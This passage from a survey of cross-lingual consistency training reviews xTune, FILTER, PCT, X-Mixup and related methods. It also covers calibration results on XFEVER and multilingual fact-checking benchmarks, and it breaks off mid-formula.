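xTune raised the average from 70.0 to 74.9 without translations, and the average reached 76.5 with them. This average also includes how often the model's answer to a question exactly matched the correct one.

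These gains are probably too large, because Zheng and colleagues took the XLM-R scores from other papers. The original XLM-R paper reported 80.9% on XNLI without translations and 83.6% with them. Compared with those scores, xTune's gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.7 without translations and from 2.2 to 1.2 with them.

The part-of-speech baseline looks even weaker. When Zheng and colleagues trained the base XLM-R themselves, it scored 75.6, three points above the borrowed score for the large model. The large model's borrowed scores were very low in Japanese (15.9) and Chinese (25.7), where xTune scored 62.7 and 69.4. These two differences add about 2.7 points to xTune's average gain over 33 languages. With the base model, xTune gained only 0.9 points over the team's own baseline on this task, and an average of 2.8 across all seven datasets.

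xTune also improved XNLI accuracy without translations by 5.4 points in Urdu and 2.2 in Swahili, although the code-switched training text had no words from either language. The Swahili gain depends on the baseline, since xTune's 73.4% is slightly below the 73.9% in the XLM-R paper. The Urdu gain holds up better. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference by Prompt-learning from Cross-lingual Templates*, list 73.3% for the large XLM-R in Urdu, and xTune got 77.1%. Hindi may have helped, since xTune did have a Hindi dictionary and the two languages share much of their everyday vocabulary.

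### The penalty and the extra data

xTune gives the model more text as well as a penalty, so the headline scores can't show which of the two helped. Zheng and colleagues separated them using the base model. They first added altered copies of the English examples to the training set, with the original labels. They then trained with example consistency, the penalty on differences between the outputs for an original and its copy. Going by the paper's formula for this stage, only the English originals had labels in that second version, and the copies appeared only in the penalty.

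| Altered copy | XNLI: labelled copies | XNLI: penalty | Parts of speech: labelled copies | Parts of speech: penalty | MLQA: labelled copies | MLQA: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword sampling | 75.3 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.7 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| Code-switching | 76.5 | 77.6 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Machine translation | 78.8 | 79.7 | – | – | 67.8 | – |

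Without any copies, the scores were 74.9 on XNLI, 75.6 on part-of-speech tagging and 65.0 on MLQA. In every comparison, using copies in the consistency penalty gave higher scores than training on them with labels. On MLQA, code-switched copies lowered the score by 1.2 points when they had labels and raised it by 2.6 when they were used in the penalty. Hard labels train the model to find the answer even where a bad dictionary entry has damaged the passage, while the penalty only trains it to give an output similar to the one for the intact passage.

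But the penalty also helps when the copy contains no other language. Putting Gaussian noise in the penalty raised XNLI accuracy by 1.4 points over the baseline. Zheng and colleagues also report the average gap between English and the other languages, which makes it possible to work out the two accuracies separately:

| Training on XNLI | English | Average of the other 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | 84.8 | 74.2 |
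| Noise, in the penalty | 86.1 | 75.6 |
| Code-switching, with labels | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| Code-switching, in the penalty | 86.1 | 77.0 |
| Translations, with labels | 85.5 | 78.3 |
| Translations, in the penalty | 86.1 | 79.2 |

With the penalty, English accuracy reaches about 86% whether the copies are noisy, code-switched or translated. Much of the penalty's benefit therefore seems to come from making the model less sensitive to small changes in its input, which helps in every language. The gap between English and the other languages depends mainly on the data. Labelled translations cut it from 10.6 points to 7.2, and using the translations in the penalty instead cut it to 6.9.

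The best estimate of what the penalty adds to ordinary translate-train comes from another experiment, which used the translations both as labelled training data and in the penalty. XNLI accuracy, averaged over five random seeds, rose from 78.8% to 80.5%.

Model consistency, which compares the new model with a frozen one on the same text, added almost nothing on XNLI. Alone it scored 78.9%, and adding it to example consistency raised the score only from 80.5% to 80.6%. It helped more on question answering, where xTune can't compare a passage with its translation directly because the answer's position changes. With translations available, the base model's F1 score on XQuAD was 75.2. Example consistency raised it to 76.1, model consistency to 77.4, and the two together to 78.1.

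Removing the stop-gradient operation lowered the score by 1.0 point on part-of-speech tagging, 0.8 on XQuAD and 0.4 on XNLI, but raised it by 0.2 on MLQA. Zheng and colleagues report averages without the spread between runs, so it's hard to know whether the smaller differences are real.

### Finding the translation of a sentence

Zheng and colleagues also used the internal vectors of models they had fine-tuned on XNLI to find each sentence's translation in a large set. This is their most direct test of whether the penalty brings the languages together. On the Tatoeba collection, the base XLM-R found the right sentence 74.2% of the time after English-only fine-tuning and 79.7% after translate-train. Example consistency raised this to 82.0%. Model consistency alone gave 79.5%, slightly worse than translate-train, as one might expect from a penalty that never compares two languages. Results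 on the BUCC collection followed the same pattern, with 79.7% for translate-train, 82.1% for example consistency and 79.0% for model consistency.

A penalty on the outputs also made the vectors in the network's middle layers more alike. This is encouraging, though similar vectors don't guarantee the same answer.

No one appears to have independently replicated xTune's full procedure. *Improving cross-lingual language understanding with consistency regularization-based fine-tuning*, also by the xTune group, extends it to cases with a few labelled examples in the target language. Other groups have tested related penalties within quite different methods, and their ablations give separate estimates of how much a penalty helps.

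### FILTER: learning from a first model's answers

*FILTER* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) feeds XLM-R an English text and its translation at the same time. The early layers process the two texts separately, the middle layers let each word draw on words in both languages, and the last layers process the texts separately again. Unlike xTune, FILTER needs a translator at test time, because it feeds in every input together with its English translation.

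FILTER's consistency term is called self-teaching. The team trains one model, records its probabilities for each translated example, and then trains a second model from scratch with those probabilities as extra targets. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{s} + \lambda \mathcal{L}^{t} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{t}_{\text{first}} \,\|\, p^{t}_{\text{second}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{s}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{t}$ are the label losses for the English text and the translation. For part-of-speech and name labelling, where the translations have no labels, $\lambda$ is zero and the first model's probabilities are the only guide. Like xTune's model consistency, this term never compares two languages. The first model did see the English version alongside the translation, though, so some information from English can reach the targets.

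| Large XLM-R with translations | XNLI | PAWS-X | Parts of speech | Names | MLQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-train | 82.6 | 90.4 | – | – | 72.8 |
| FILTER | 83.6 | 91.2 | 75.5 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| FILTER with self-teaching | 83.9 | 91.4 | 76.2 | 67.7 | 76.2 |

Self-teaching added 0.3 points on XNLI and 1.0 on labelling names. Fang and colleagues expected this difference because self-teaching supplies missing labels for names but only softens existing ones for XNLI. Nearly half of the XNLI gain came from Urdu, which rose from 77.4% to 79.1%, while English and Thai fell slightly. *Revisiting Language Encoding in Learning Multilingual Representations* (2021) reports that XNLI has 5,010 test items per language. With that many items, an accuracy of about 84% in one language has a standard error of half a point. A gain of 0.3 points from what seems to be a single run is weak evidence.

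For labelling names, *ConNER* (2022) compares predictions in two languages directly. It translates unlabelled target-language text into English and penalises differences between the two sets of predictions. Pulling the target-language predictions towards the English ones worked better than the reverse, and a penalty in both directions had the best average score. This supports the assumption behind one-way penalties that English predictions are usually the better guide, but it also suggests that the target-language predictions contain useful information.

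### PCT: one question with two sets of prompt words

Because translations are not always available, Qi and colleagues tried translating only a few words of each example. Their method, PCT, rewrites each XNLI example as the premise, then "Question:" and the hypothesis, then "Answer:" and a gap that the model fills with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". A second version puts the words "Question" and "Answer" in another language, such as Chinese, and leaves the premise and hypothesis in English. Training uses a KL penalty in both directions to reduce differences between the model's probabilities for the two versions.

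On XNLI, this raised the base XLM-R model from 74.2% to 75.3% and the large model from 80.4% to 81.3%, without any translated examples. On PAWS-X, the gains were 1.1 and 1.9 points, respectively.

Their ablations with the base model separate the effect of the penalty from that of the prompts. Training with English prompt words alone gave 73.9%. Adding the second versions without the penalty gave 74.7%, and including the penalty gave 75.3%, so the penalty raised the score by 0.6 points on average. It raised the Swahili score by 2.0 points, while French and Thai scored marginally higher without it.

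PCT as a whole helped most when there was little training data. With 16 examples per label, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 33.7%, no better than guessing among three labels, while PCT averaged 43.1%. With 256 examples per label, PCT's lead shrank to 2.9 points.

With a full set of translated training data, the large XLM-R scored 83.1% with PCT, slightly below the 83.6% it scored with ordinary translate-train. The biggest drop was in Urdu, from 78.1% to 75.1%. Qi and colleagues suspect translation errors, but ordinary translate-train also used translated data and did better. Perhaps PCT doesn't help once the model has seen whole examples in every language. The experiment changed the prompts and the penalty together, so it doesn't show that the penalty itself lowered the scores.

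*Enhancing Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference by Soft Prompting with Multilingual Verbalizer* builds on PCT. It replaces the fixed prompt words with trainable vectors, swaps some words of the example for dictionary translations, and accepts answer words in several languages. The text describes a penalty that pulls the answer for the altered example towards the answer for the original, but the formula adds the KL divergence in both directions. Over five runs, the method beat PCT by 4.4 points with one example per label and by 8.9 with eight. The two methods differ in several ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty either.

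### Mixing two languages inside the network

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Cross-lingual Transfer by Manifold Mixup*, give the model vectors that lie partway between two languages. Their method, X-Mixup, runs a text and its English translation through XLM-R. At one chosen layer, each word in the target language gathers information from the English words, which produces a second, English-influenced vector for that word. The method then blends the two:

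$$\tilde{h}_T = \mathrm{LN}\bigl(\lambda\, h_{T|S} + (1-\lambda)\, h_T\bigr)$$

Here $h_T$ is the word's own vector, $h_{T|S}$ is the English-influenced one, and LN is a standard rescaling step. The model sets $\lambda$ for each text, up to 0.5, according to how clearly the words of the two versions match, so a poor translation should have less influence. The loss also includes a KL penalty on the outputs and a squared-error penalty on the vectors for the whole texts.

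X-Mixup has to mix at test time too, so it translates each input into English. During training, it gradually replaces the original English with English that has been translated into another language and back, because the test-time English is also translated. For XNLI and PAWS-X, it gets the final answer by averaging the probabilities for the input and its English translation.

The large model got 85.3% on XNLI, compared with 84.8% for xTune and 83.9% for FILTER. xTune had the better average over the seven datasets, 76.5 against 75.5, mostly because of TyDiQA.

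Yang and colleagues also claim that X-Mixup beats xTune when both use the base model and only machine translation, with 80.4% on XNLI against 79.7%. But that xTune figure comes from the version with example consistency alone and labels only on the English text. The full xTune, which also uses only machine translation on this task, scored 80.6%. X-Mixup's lead is clearer on MLQA, where its F1 score is 71.2 against 69.7 for the full xTune.

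With the full X-Mixup method, the large model reached 85.3% accuracy on XNLI. Accuracy fell to 84.3% without the KL penalty, 84.6% without the squared-error penalty and 84.2% without either. The KL penalty therefore added 1.0 point when combined with the squared-error penalty but only 0.4 on its own. Removing the mixing lowered accuracy more, by 2.4 points. Mixing during training but not at test time gave 84.0%, so about half of the benefit of mixing depends on having a translator for every query.

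The estimates from these papers are fairly consistent. On XNLI, a penalty on the outputs raised scores by 0.6 points in PCT, 1.0 in X-Mixup and 1.7 in xTune's comparison with labelled translations. Adding translated training data to the base XLM-R raised its score by 3.9 points. A developer who can use only one of the two methods should choose the translations.

### Do more similar vectors help?

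Yang and colleagues first observed that languages whose vectors are more like the English ones also have better accuracy. In translate-train models, the rank correlation was 0.69 on XNLI and 0.93 on PAWS-X. X-Mixup made the vectors in every language more like the English ones, but the languages whose vectors changed most weren't the ones that gained most accuracy. On their similarity scale from 0 to 1, Swahili and Urdu both rose by 0.09, but accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and 1.9 in Urdu.

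In a more recent study, *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) carried out alignment and fine-tuning as separate steps. They first trained the base XLM-R to give similar vectors to matching text in one of four language pairs, such as German and English or Japanese and Kazakh, using seven combinations of training objectives. They then fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it in nine other languages, with three runs per version.

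Alignment had little effect when the whole network was fine-tuned. It changed accuracy by between −4 and +1 points on classifying sentences by topic, and by between −3 and +4 on labelling parts of speech. When the encoder was frozen and only the classifier was trained, alignment between whole sentences raised topic accuracy by 10 to 15 points, from a baseline of 72%. But ordinary XLM-R reached 88% with full fine-tuning, so alignment mostly made up for not training the encoder.

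Veitsman and colleagues also compared the gradients of the alignment objective and the task, and found that they were often close to perpendicular. An update that improves alignment may therefore do almost nothing for the task. This may explain why a penalty on the task's own outputs during fine-tuning, like xTune's, can succeed where general alignment doesn't, though the comparison isn't a direct test of xTune.

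Some recent results are positive. *BERT-JEPA* (2026) trains XLM-R to give translations similar sentence vectors before fine-tuning it on English. Over five runs, its bilingual version beat ordinary XLM-R on XNLI in every language. *XITE* (2026) uses a simpler method related to X-Mixup. It adds the vector of an English text to the vector of a matching text in the target language, then trains the classifier on the sum.

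Better encoders haven't eliminated the gap between languages. The base mmBERT, which Marone and colleagues released in 2025, scores 85.9% on XNLI in English and 71.1% in Hindi, a gap of 14.8 points. Qi and colleagues list scores of 84.6% and 69.8% for the base XLM-R, which is the same gap. A larger generative model doesn't eliminate it either. When *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) fine-tuned three models in the same way for inference, Gemma 2 9B beat XLM-R by 7.8 points in English but by only 0.4 in other languages. XLM-R was well ahead of Gemma at labelling words in those languages.

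### Accuracy without agreement

xTune, FILTER, PCT and X-Mixup all train models to be more consistent, but their papers don't report how often a model gives the same answer in two languages. They report accuracy in each language, and some also report the average accuracy gap between English and the other languages. As an earlier section explained, this gap is only the minimum amount of disagreement.

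Fang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both compare their XLM-R systems with a translate-train gap of 7.3 points on XNLI, but that figure matches the scores of mBERT, a weaker model. The gap for the large XLM-R with translate-train is 6.4 points.

The accuracies in each language do limit how much agreement with English each method could have produced on XNLI. All four rows are for the large XLM-R with translations:

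| Method | English | Average of the other 14 | Possible agreement with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-train | 88.6% | 82.2% | 70.8–93.6% |
| FILTER with self-teaching | 89.5% | 83.5% | 73.0–94.0% |
| xTune | 89.9% | 84.4% | 74.3–94.5% |
| X-Mixup | 89.9% | 84.9% | 74.8–95.0% |

The ranges overlap almost completely. xTune very likely makes answers agree more often, since it penalizes disagreement and its accuracy went up. But these figures don't show how much agreement rose, whether any increase goes beyond what better accuracy alone would bring, or whether some of the new agreement is on wrong answers.

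The consistency tests by Ai and colleagues don't fill this gap, because their versions of XLM-R had no task classifier. To test this directly on XNLI, a team with saved predictions would only need to count how often the predictions match across languages, with and without the penalty.

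## Fine-tuning experiments on checking claims

XFEVER is the closest existing test of whether a consistency penalty helps with fact-checking, because it presents the same claims and evidence in six languages. It is based on FEVER, a collection of 185,445 English claims that people checked against Wikipedia. Chang and colleagues took a version limited to claims that need only one sentence of evidence and used DeepL to translate every claim and its evidence into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese. This gave 178,059 training pairs and 11,710 test pairs per language.

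### Training on English alone

Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned several encoders on the English pairs only. RoBERTa, the English-only model mentioned earlier, shows how much multilingual pre-training matters:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Indonesian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 90.1% | 79.2% | 72.2% | 54.3% | 39.0% | 37.5% |
| mBERT | 87.9% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
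| XLM-R, large | 89.5% | 87.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% | 82.0% | 83.1% |

RoBERTa is slightly better than XLM-R in English, but in Japanese and Chinese it barely beats a program that always answers *refuted*, which would be right on 37.2% of the test pairs.

The bound given earlier implies that XLM-R's answers in English and Japanese differ on between 7.5% and 28.5% of claims. For mBERT, the range is 15.5% to 39.7%.

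### Mixing translations in, or pairing them

Chang and colleagues then trained on the translations in two ways. In mixed training, they shuffled the English examples and all the translations together. In paired training, each item was an English example with one of its translations, so the loss could penalize differences between the two. The table gives average accuracy over the six languages.

| Training | mBERT | XLM-R, large |
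|---|---|---|
| English only | 82.2% | 85.5% |
| Mixed | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| Paired, no penalty | 84.4% | 88.3% |
| Paired, one-way KL | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Paired, Jeffreys | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| Paired, Jensen–Shannon | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| Paired, squared error on encoder vectors | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Paired, cosine distance on encoder vectors | 85.3% | 88.1% |

For XLM-R, mixing in the translations added 3.1 points, and no penalty beat that result or even paired training without a penalty. For mBERT, the penalties recovered up to 1.0 of the 2.1 points lost by switching from mixed to paired training. Combining the Jensen–Shannon and squared-error penalties gave 85.3% for mBERT and 88.0% for XLM-R, no better than using one alone.

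Pairing probably lowers accuracy for reasons that have little to do with consistency. It also gives English half of the label loss instead of a sixth. Even in English, mBERT's accuracy was lower with pairs (87.0%) than with mixing (88.1%), and in Japanese it fell much further, from 85.4% to 79.8%. Perhaps mBERT memorised English examples because training repeated each one so often.

The comparison would be fairer if the English label term in each pair counted for a fifth as much, because every example would then have the same total weight as in mixed training. Pairing translations with each other, such as Japanese with Indonesian, would also reduce the share of English. Without such a control, the experiment can't show whether a penalty would improve on the best ordinary training.

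The penalties helped mBERT most in Japanese, where pairing had hurt it most. Cosine distance on the encoder's vectors raised accuracy to 83.0% in Japanese, but by well under a point in Spanish and French. XLM-R already reached 87.4% in Japanese without a penalty, so there was less to repair. Zheng and colleagues found a larger benefit on XNLI, where their penalty added 1.7 points to training on labelled translations, but they used the smaller base version of XLM-R.

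Many of these differences are too small to interpret. With 11,710 test pairs, an accuracy of 88% in one language has a standard error of about 0.3 points from the choice of claims alone. Chang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much their results would vary with a different random seed. In Keung and colleagues' repeated runs of mBERT on XNLI, accuracy varied by about a point in English and three or four points in Swahili and Thai. Those models trained only on English, and training on every language should reduce the variation, but a 0.2-point gap between two versions of XLM-R still means very little. Mixed training's 2.1-point lead over plain pairs for mBERT is harder to attribute to chance.

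### Did the answers agree more often?

XFEVER is well suited to measuring agreement, since every claim exists in all six languages. Chang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration instead, so once again only the limits are available. For the large XLM-R in English and Japanese they are:

| Training | English | Japanese | Answers that could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 89.5% | 82.0% | 7.5–28.5% |
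| Mixed | 89.7% | 88.1% | 1.6–22.2% |
| Paired, no penalty | 89.7% | 87.4% | 2.3–22.9% |
| Paired, Jensen–Shannon | 89.7% | 87.1% | 2.6–23.2% |

The last three accuracy ranges are nearly identical, but the Jensen–Shannon penalty could still have removed most of the disagreements that remained after paired training, or none of them. It probably removed some, since it penalizes disagreement, but nobody has published the number of disagreements.

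### Calibration error

The clear benefit in XFEVER is that the penalties make a model's confidence more trustworthy. This matters to a fact-checking service that publishes confident verdicts automatically and sends the doubtful ones to a person. If the model is overconfident in Japanese, a threshold that works in English will let through too many wrong Japanese verdicts.

Calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Chang and colleagues take the probability of the winning label as the model's confidence and sort the answers into 20 equal ranges of confidence, called bins. If $B_i$ is the set of answers in bin $i$ and $N$ is the total number of answers, the error is

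$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_i) - \text{confidence}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers that fall into two bins. The first bin has 800 answers with an average confidence of 98%, and 90% of them are right, a gap of 8 points. The second has 200 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 65% of them are right, a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 points. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the error.

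A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. A program that answered *refuted* to every XFEVER test claim with a confidence of 37.2% would have a calibration error of zero.

Here are the errors in percentage points, with the average over all six languages for mBERT and more detail for the large XLM-R:

| Training | mBERT, average | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, English | XLM-R, Japanese |
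|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 9.1 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| Mixed | 5.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Paired, no penalty | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Paired, one-way KL | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Paired, Jeffreys | 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Paired, Jensen–Shannon | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Paired, squared error on encoder vectors | 7.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Paired, cosine distance on encoder vectors | 8.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

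The Jensen–Shannon penalty cut XLM-R's average error from 5.0 to 2.8 points, and mBERT's from 7.5 to 3.3. Penalties on the vectors had little effect and sometimes made calibration worse. These results fit the assumption in Chang and colleagues' confidence-penalty argument that the benefit comes from changing the output probabilities directly, but they don't prove that the entropy terms are responsible.

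XLM-R improved more in English than in Japanese. With Jensen–Shannon, its error fell by more than half in English but only from 3.7 to 3.1 in Japanese. One-way KL reduced the English error even further but increased the Japanese error. The same happened with mBERT, whose Japanese error rose from 7.6 to 8.4. When nothing is held fixed, one-way KL can lower the score of a correct English answer while raising the Japanese one, as in the worked example earlier. It may therefore have reduced overconfidence in English and increased it in Japanese.

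XLM-R with the Jensen–Shannon penalty is 0.5 points less accurate than with mixed training, the more accurate baseline, but its calibration error is 3.6 points lower. A service that relies on confidence thresholds might well accept that trade-off if there were no easier way to get the same calibration.

### A cheaper way to correct confidence

The standard alternative is temperature scaling, which adjusts a model after training. It divides all the label scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. A developer chooses the temperature that gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels of held-out examples. In the Roman Atwood example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, which changes the probabilities to 51%, 31% and 19%.

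Temperature scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so it never changes a model's answer. It can halve the model's calibration error without changing any disagreement between its English and Japanese answers. Better calibration in XFEVER is therefore not evidence of better agreement.

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, tested this method on the large XLM-R after fine-tuning it on English XNLI. Its calibration error was 7.3 points in English, 19.1 in Swahili and an average of 13.3 across the 14 languages other than English. Temperature scaling with only English held-out data cut that average to 6.7, and adding label smoothing during training cut it to 4.9. Neither step used translated examples. With label smoothing and a separate temperature for each language, chosen from held-out data in that language, the average fell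 to 4.1.

They also found that calibration error tended to be higher in languages whose grammar is less like English (a correlation of −0.88 with similarity) and in those with less pre-training text (−0.80). A single temperature chosen on English can't fully correct for this, because Swahili needs a larger correction than French. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) found that, for question answering, a temperature chosen on a fairly small multilingual set worked better than one chosen on a larger English set, and helped even in languages missing from the multilingual set.

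*Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language* (2023) describes a fact-checking system for Czech, English, Polish and Slovak whose encoders often gave their verdicts more than 99% confidence in early trials. The system's developers added temperature scaling to correct this.

XFEVER doesn't compare the Jensen–Shannon penalty with temperature scaling or label smoothing. The obvious alternative is mixed training followed by temperature scaling, which would keep the 88.6% accuracy and add almost no computation. Ahuja and colleagues' results suggest that it could calibrate the model almost as well, but their task and training data were different, so their calibration errors aren't directly comparable with XFEVER's.

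### Human and machine translations

Nearly all the XFEVER results come from text that DeepL translated, whereas a fact-checker will mostly see text that people wrote. To check whether this matters, Chang and colleagues took 600 test pairs, 200 with each label, and had professionals translate them into the five languages. They then compared accuracy on the two sets of translations:

| Model and training | DeepL | Professional |
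|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English only | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| XLM-R large, English only | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| mBERT, mixed | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| XLM-R large, mixed | 86.9% | 86.2% |

The averages differ by at most 0.7 points, and Chang and colleagues attribute this small difference to DeepL's accuracy. Both models trained on DeepL's translations did slightly worse on the professional ones, which would be expected if they had partly adapted to DeepL's style. But 0.7 points is only about 21 of the 3,000 answers, and with only 600 claims, a real loss of about a point on human text could easily go unnoticed.

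The results for single languages vary more. With mixed training, XLM-R scored 2.5 points lower on the professional Chinese translations than on DeepL's, a difference of 15 claims. After English-only training, both models did better on the professional Japanese translations than on DeepL's, by 2.9 points for mBERT and 2.4 for XLM-R. The spelling of names may be one reason. In a published example about the actor Simon Pegg, the professional translator left his name in Latin letters, while DeepL spelled it in Japanese characters. A name in Latin letters gives the encoder the same subwords as in English. If many of the professional translations do this, the Japanese test partly measures how translators write names.

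DeepL's translations also contain small errors. The Spanish version of the evidence about Pegg and Nick Frost, who wrote a film together, uses a singular verb instead of a plural one. The Chinese version of the "vlogs" example says "blog", as the Japanese one does. Neither error changes the label.

*CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) describes a Czech version of FEVER that takes its evidence from the introductions of Czech Wikipedia articles. Annotators checked 1,257 claims that the English evidence had supported or refuted, and found that the original label was still valid for only 66% of them. The claim was mistranslated in 5% of cases, but in 28% the Czech article lacked the necessary information. A system that answers *supported* in English and *not enough information* in Czech may then be right both times. XFEVER avoids this problem by translating the evidence along with the claim, so it tests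 the encoder well but is a poor test of a complete system that searches for evidence in each language.

DeepL handles XFEVER's five target languages well, so the results may not carry over to languages with weaker translation. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) linked facts from the database Wikidata to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. They trained claim-checking models on this text and compared them with models trained on data translated by another system, NLLB-200. The models trained on original text scored 7.5 F1 points higher on X-FACT, a collection of real claims. The advantage was largest in languages that NLLB-200 translates poorly.

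### Real claims in 25 languages

FEVER's claims are short statements that annotators wrote for the dataset. Gupta and Srikumar (2021) collected *X-FACT*, a dataset of 31,189 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, in 25 languages other than English. They mapped the fact-checkers' different rating scales onto seven labels: five from *true* to *false*, one for claims that are hard to categorise and one for anything else. One test set has new claims from the same websites as the training data, another has claims in the training languages from other websites, and a third has claims in 12 languages absent from training.

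Their score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On familiar websites, mBERT scored 41.9 with search-engine snippets as evidence and 38.2 with the claim alone, which suggests that it relied heavily on wording typical of true or false claims. In a sample of 100 Hindi claims, the snippets contained enough information to settle only 45%, while the full web pages contained enough for 83%.

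Later experiments got much higher scores. Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *When Scale Meets Diversity*, fine-tuned the base versions of XLM-R and mT5 and also tested three generative models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, fine-tuned generative models on either the snippets or longer passages from the full web pages. Where a row covers three generative models, it gives the best score in each column:

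| System | Familiar websites | New websites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, snippets and metadata (Gupta and Srikumar) | 41.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| mT5 base (Shcharbakova and colleagues) | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| XLM-R base (Shcharbakova and colleagues) | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| Generative models (Shcharbakova and colleagues) | 16.9 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| Generative models, snippets (Kumar and colleagues) | 46 | 30 | 22 |
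| Generative models, full pages (Kumar and colleagues) | 67 | 41 | 30 |
| The same, all text translated into English (Kumar and colleagues) | 66 | 41 | 37 |

mBERT's score fell from 41.9 to 16.0 on new languages, but it was just as low on new websites in languages it had trained on. Each website has its own topics and rating habits, and a change of website seems to account for most of the drop. XLM-R lost 10.1 points on new websites and 14.5 on new languages, so language itself explains at most a modest part of the loss. The new-website test has no claims rated *mostly true* or *mostly false*, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others.

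Shcharbakova and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of XLM-R without changing the encoder. This version scored 41.3 on new languages, only 1.9 points below full fine-tuning, so most of XLM-R's ability to handle these languages came from pre-training.

The very low scores of their generative models probably reflect the training set-up more than the kind of model, since Kumar and colleagues got far higher scores from models of the same general kind using the same sort of snippets. Still, the small XLM-R has the best score in the table on new languages. The generative models' scores on those languages rose from between 24 and 30 to 36 or 37 when Kumar and colleagues translated everything into English, but they changed the search model at the same time, so translation may not account for the whole gain.

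X-FACT can't show whether a model gives the same claim the same verdict in every language, because each language has different claims. A model might score 60 in Portuguese and 40 in Bengali because the Bengali claims are harder, even if it would give every claim the same verdict in both languages.

*PolyTruth* (Gouliev, Wang and Waters, 2025) has the same limitation. It tested mBERT, XLM-R and three other models on 60,486 statements in more than 25 languages, without giving them any evidence. The best model, an encoder called RemBERT, was right 87.1% of the time. A second limitation is that the false statements came from fact-checkers, but a language model wrote most or all of the true ones, many of them as corrections, so a classifier could score well by recognising the style of a correction.

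### Claims about images

In *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) collected 6,980 claims about 4,982 images from fact-checkers in 17 countries and asked generative models that accept images to give verdicts. The claims are in ten languages, and difficulty did not follow the amount of training text in each language. Telugu had the highest scores overall, ahead of several languages with much more text online, although it was among the worst languages for the open models. GPT-4o-mini did worst in Turkish, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was weak in Spanish and Tamil.

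Each claim in M4FC exists in only one or two languages, so these gaps could come from the claims as much as from the models. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o write true claims to replace some of the false ones and balance the test, and they warn of language-related biases in the multilingual data. The claims in two languages would allow a direct count of matching verdicts, but the paper doesn't report one. *Poly-FEVER* (2025) would allow a larger count because it has every claim in 11 languages, but its developers built it to test generative models.

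## Consistency training of generative models

A consistency penalty for a classifier compares two short lists of label probabilities. A generative model has no fixed list of labels to compare, because its answer can be any text. Its English and Yoruba answers to the same question also consist of different tokens, often differing in number and order.

Some researchers restrict the model to a set of candidate answers and compare the probability of each candidate with that of its translation. Others let the model write freely and compare only the final answer, such as the number at the end of a maths solution.

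In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep a penalty on every token. Their method, COPSD, uses one model as both student and teacher. The student gets a maths problem in Yoruba and writes a solution in Yoruba. The teacher, a frozen copy, gets the same problem with its English translation and a correct English solution, and assigns probabilities to each next token of the student's text. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Both predict the next token of the same Yoruba text, so COPSD, like xTune's model consistency, doesn't require matching words across languages.

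After COPSD training on 500 problems translated into 17 African languages, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights solved 15.5% of test problems in at least one of 12 attempts, up from 9.1%. A version with 8 billion weights improved from 19.4% to 23.6%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers barely changed either model's score, probably because the models solved too few problems to earn the reward often. But COPSD needs correct English solutions, so its gains don't come from consistency alone.

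### Translate, answer, translate back

In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu and colleagues use round-trip translation to define consistency for any kind of answer. For example, a Japanese question is translated into English, the model answers it in English, and the answer is translated back into Japanese. The model is consistent if these answers have the same distribution as the answers it gives when asked directly in Japanese.

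Let $\tau$ stand for the translator's probabilities and $p_2$ for the model's answers in the second language. The probability of getting answer $y$ to question $x_1$ by the round trip is

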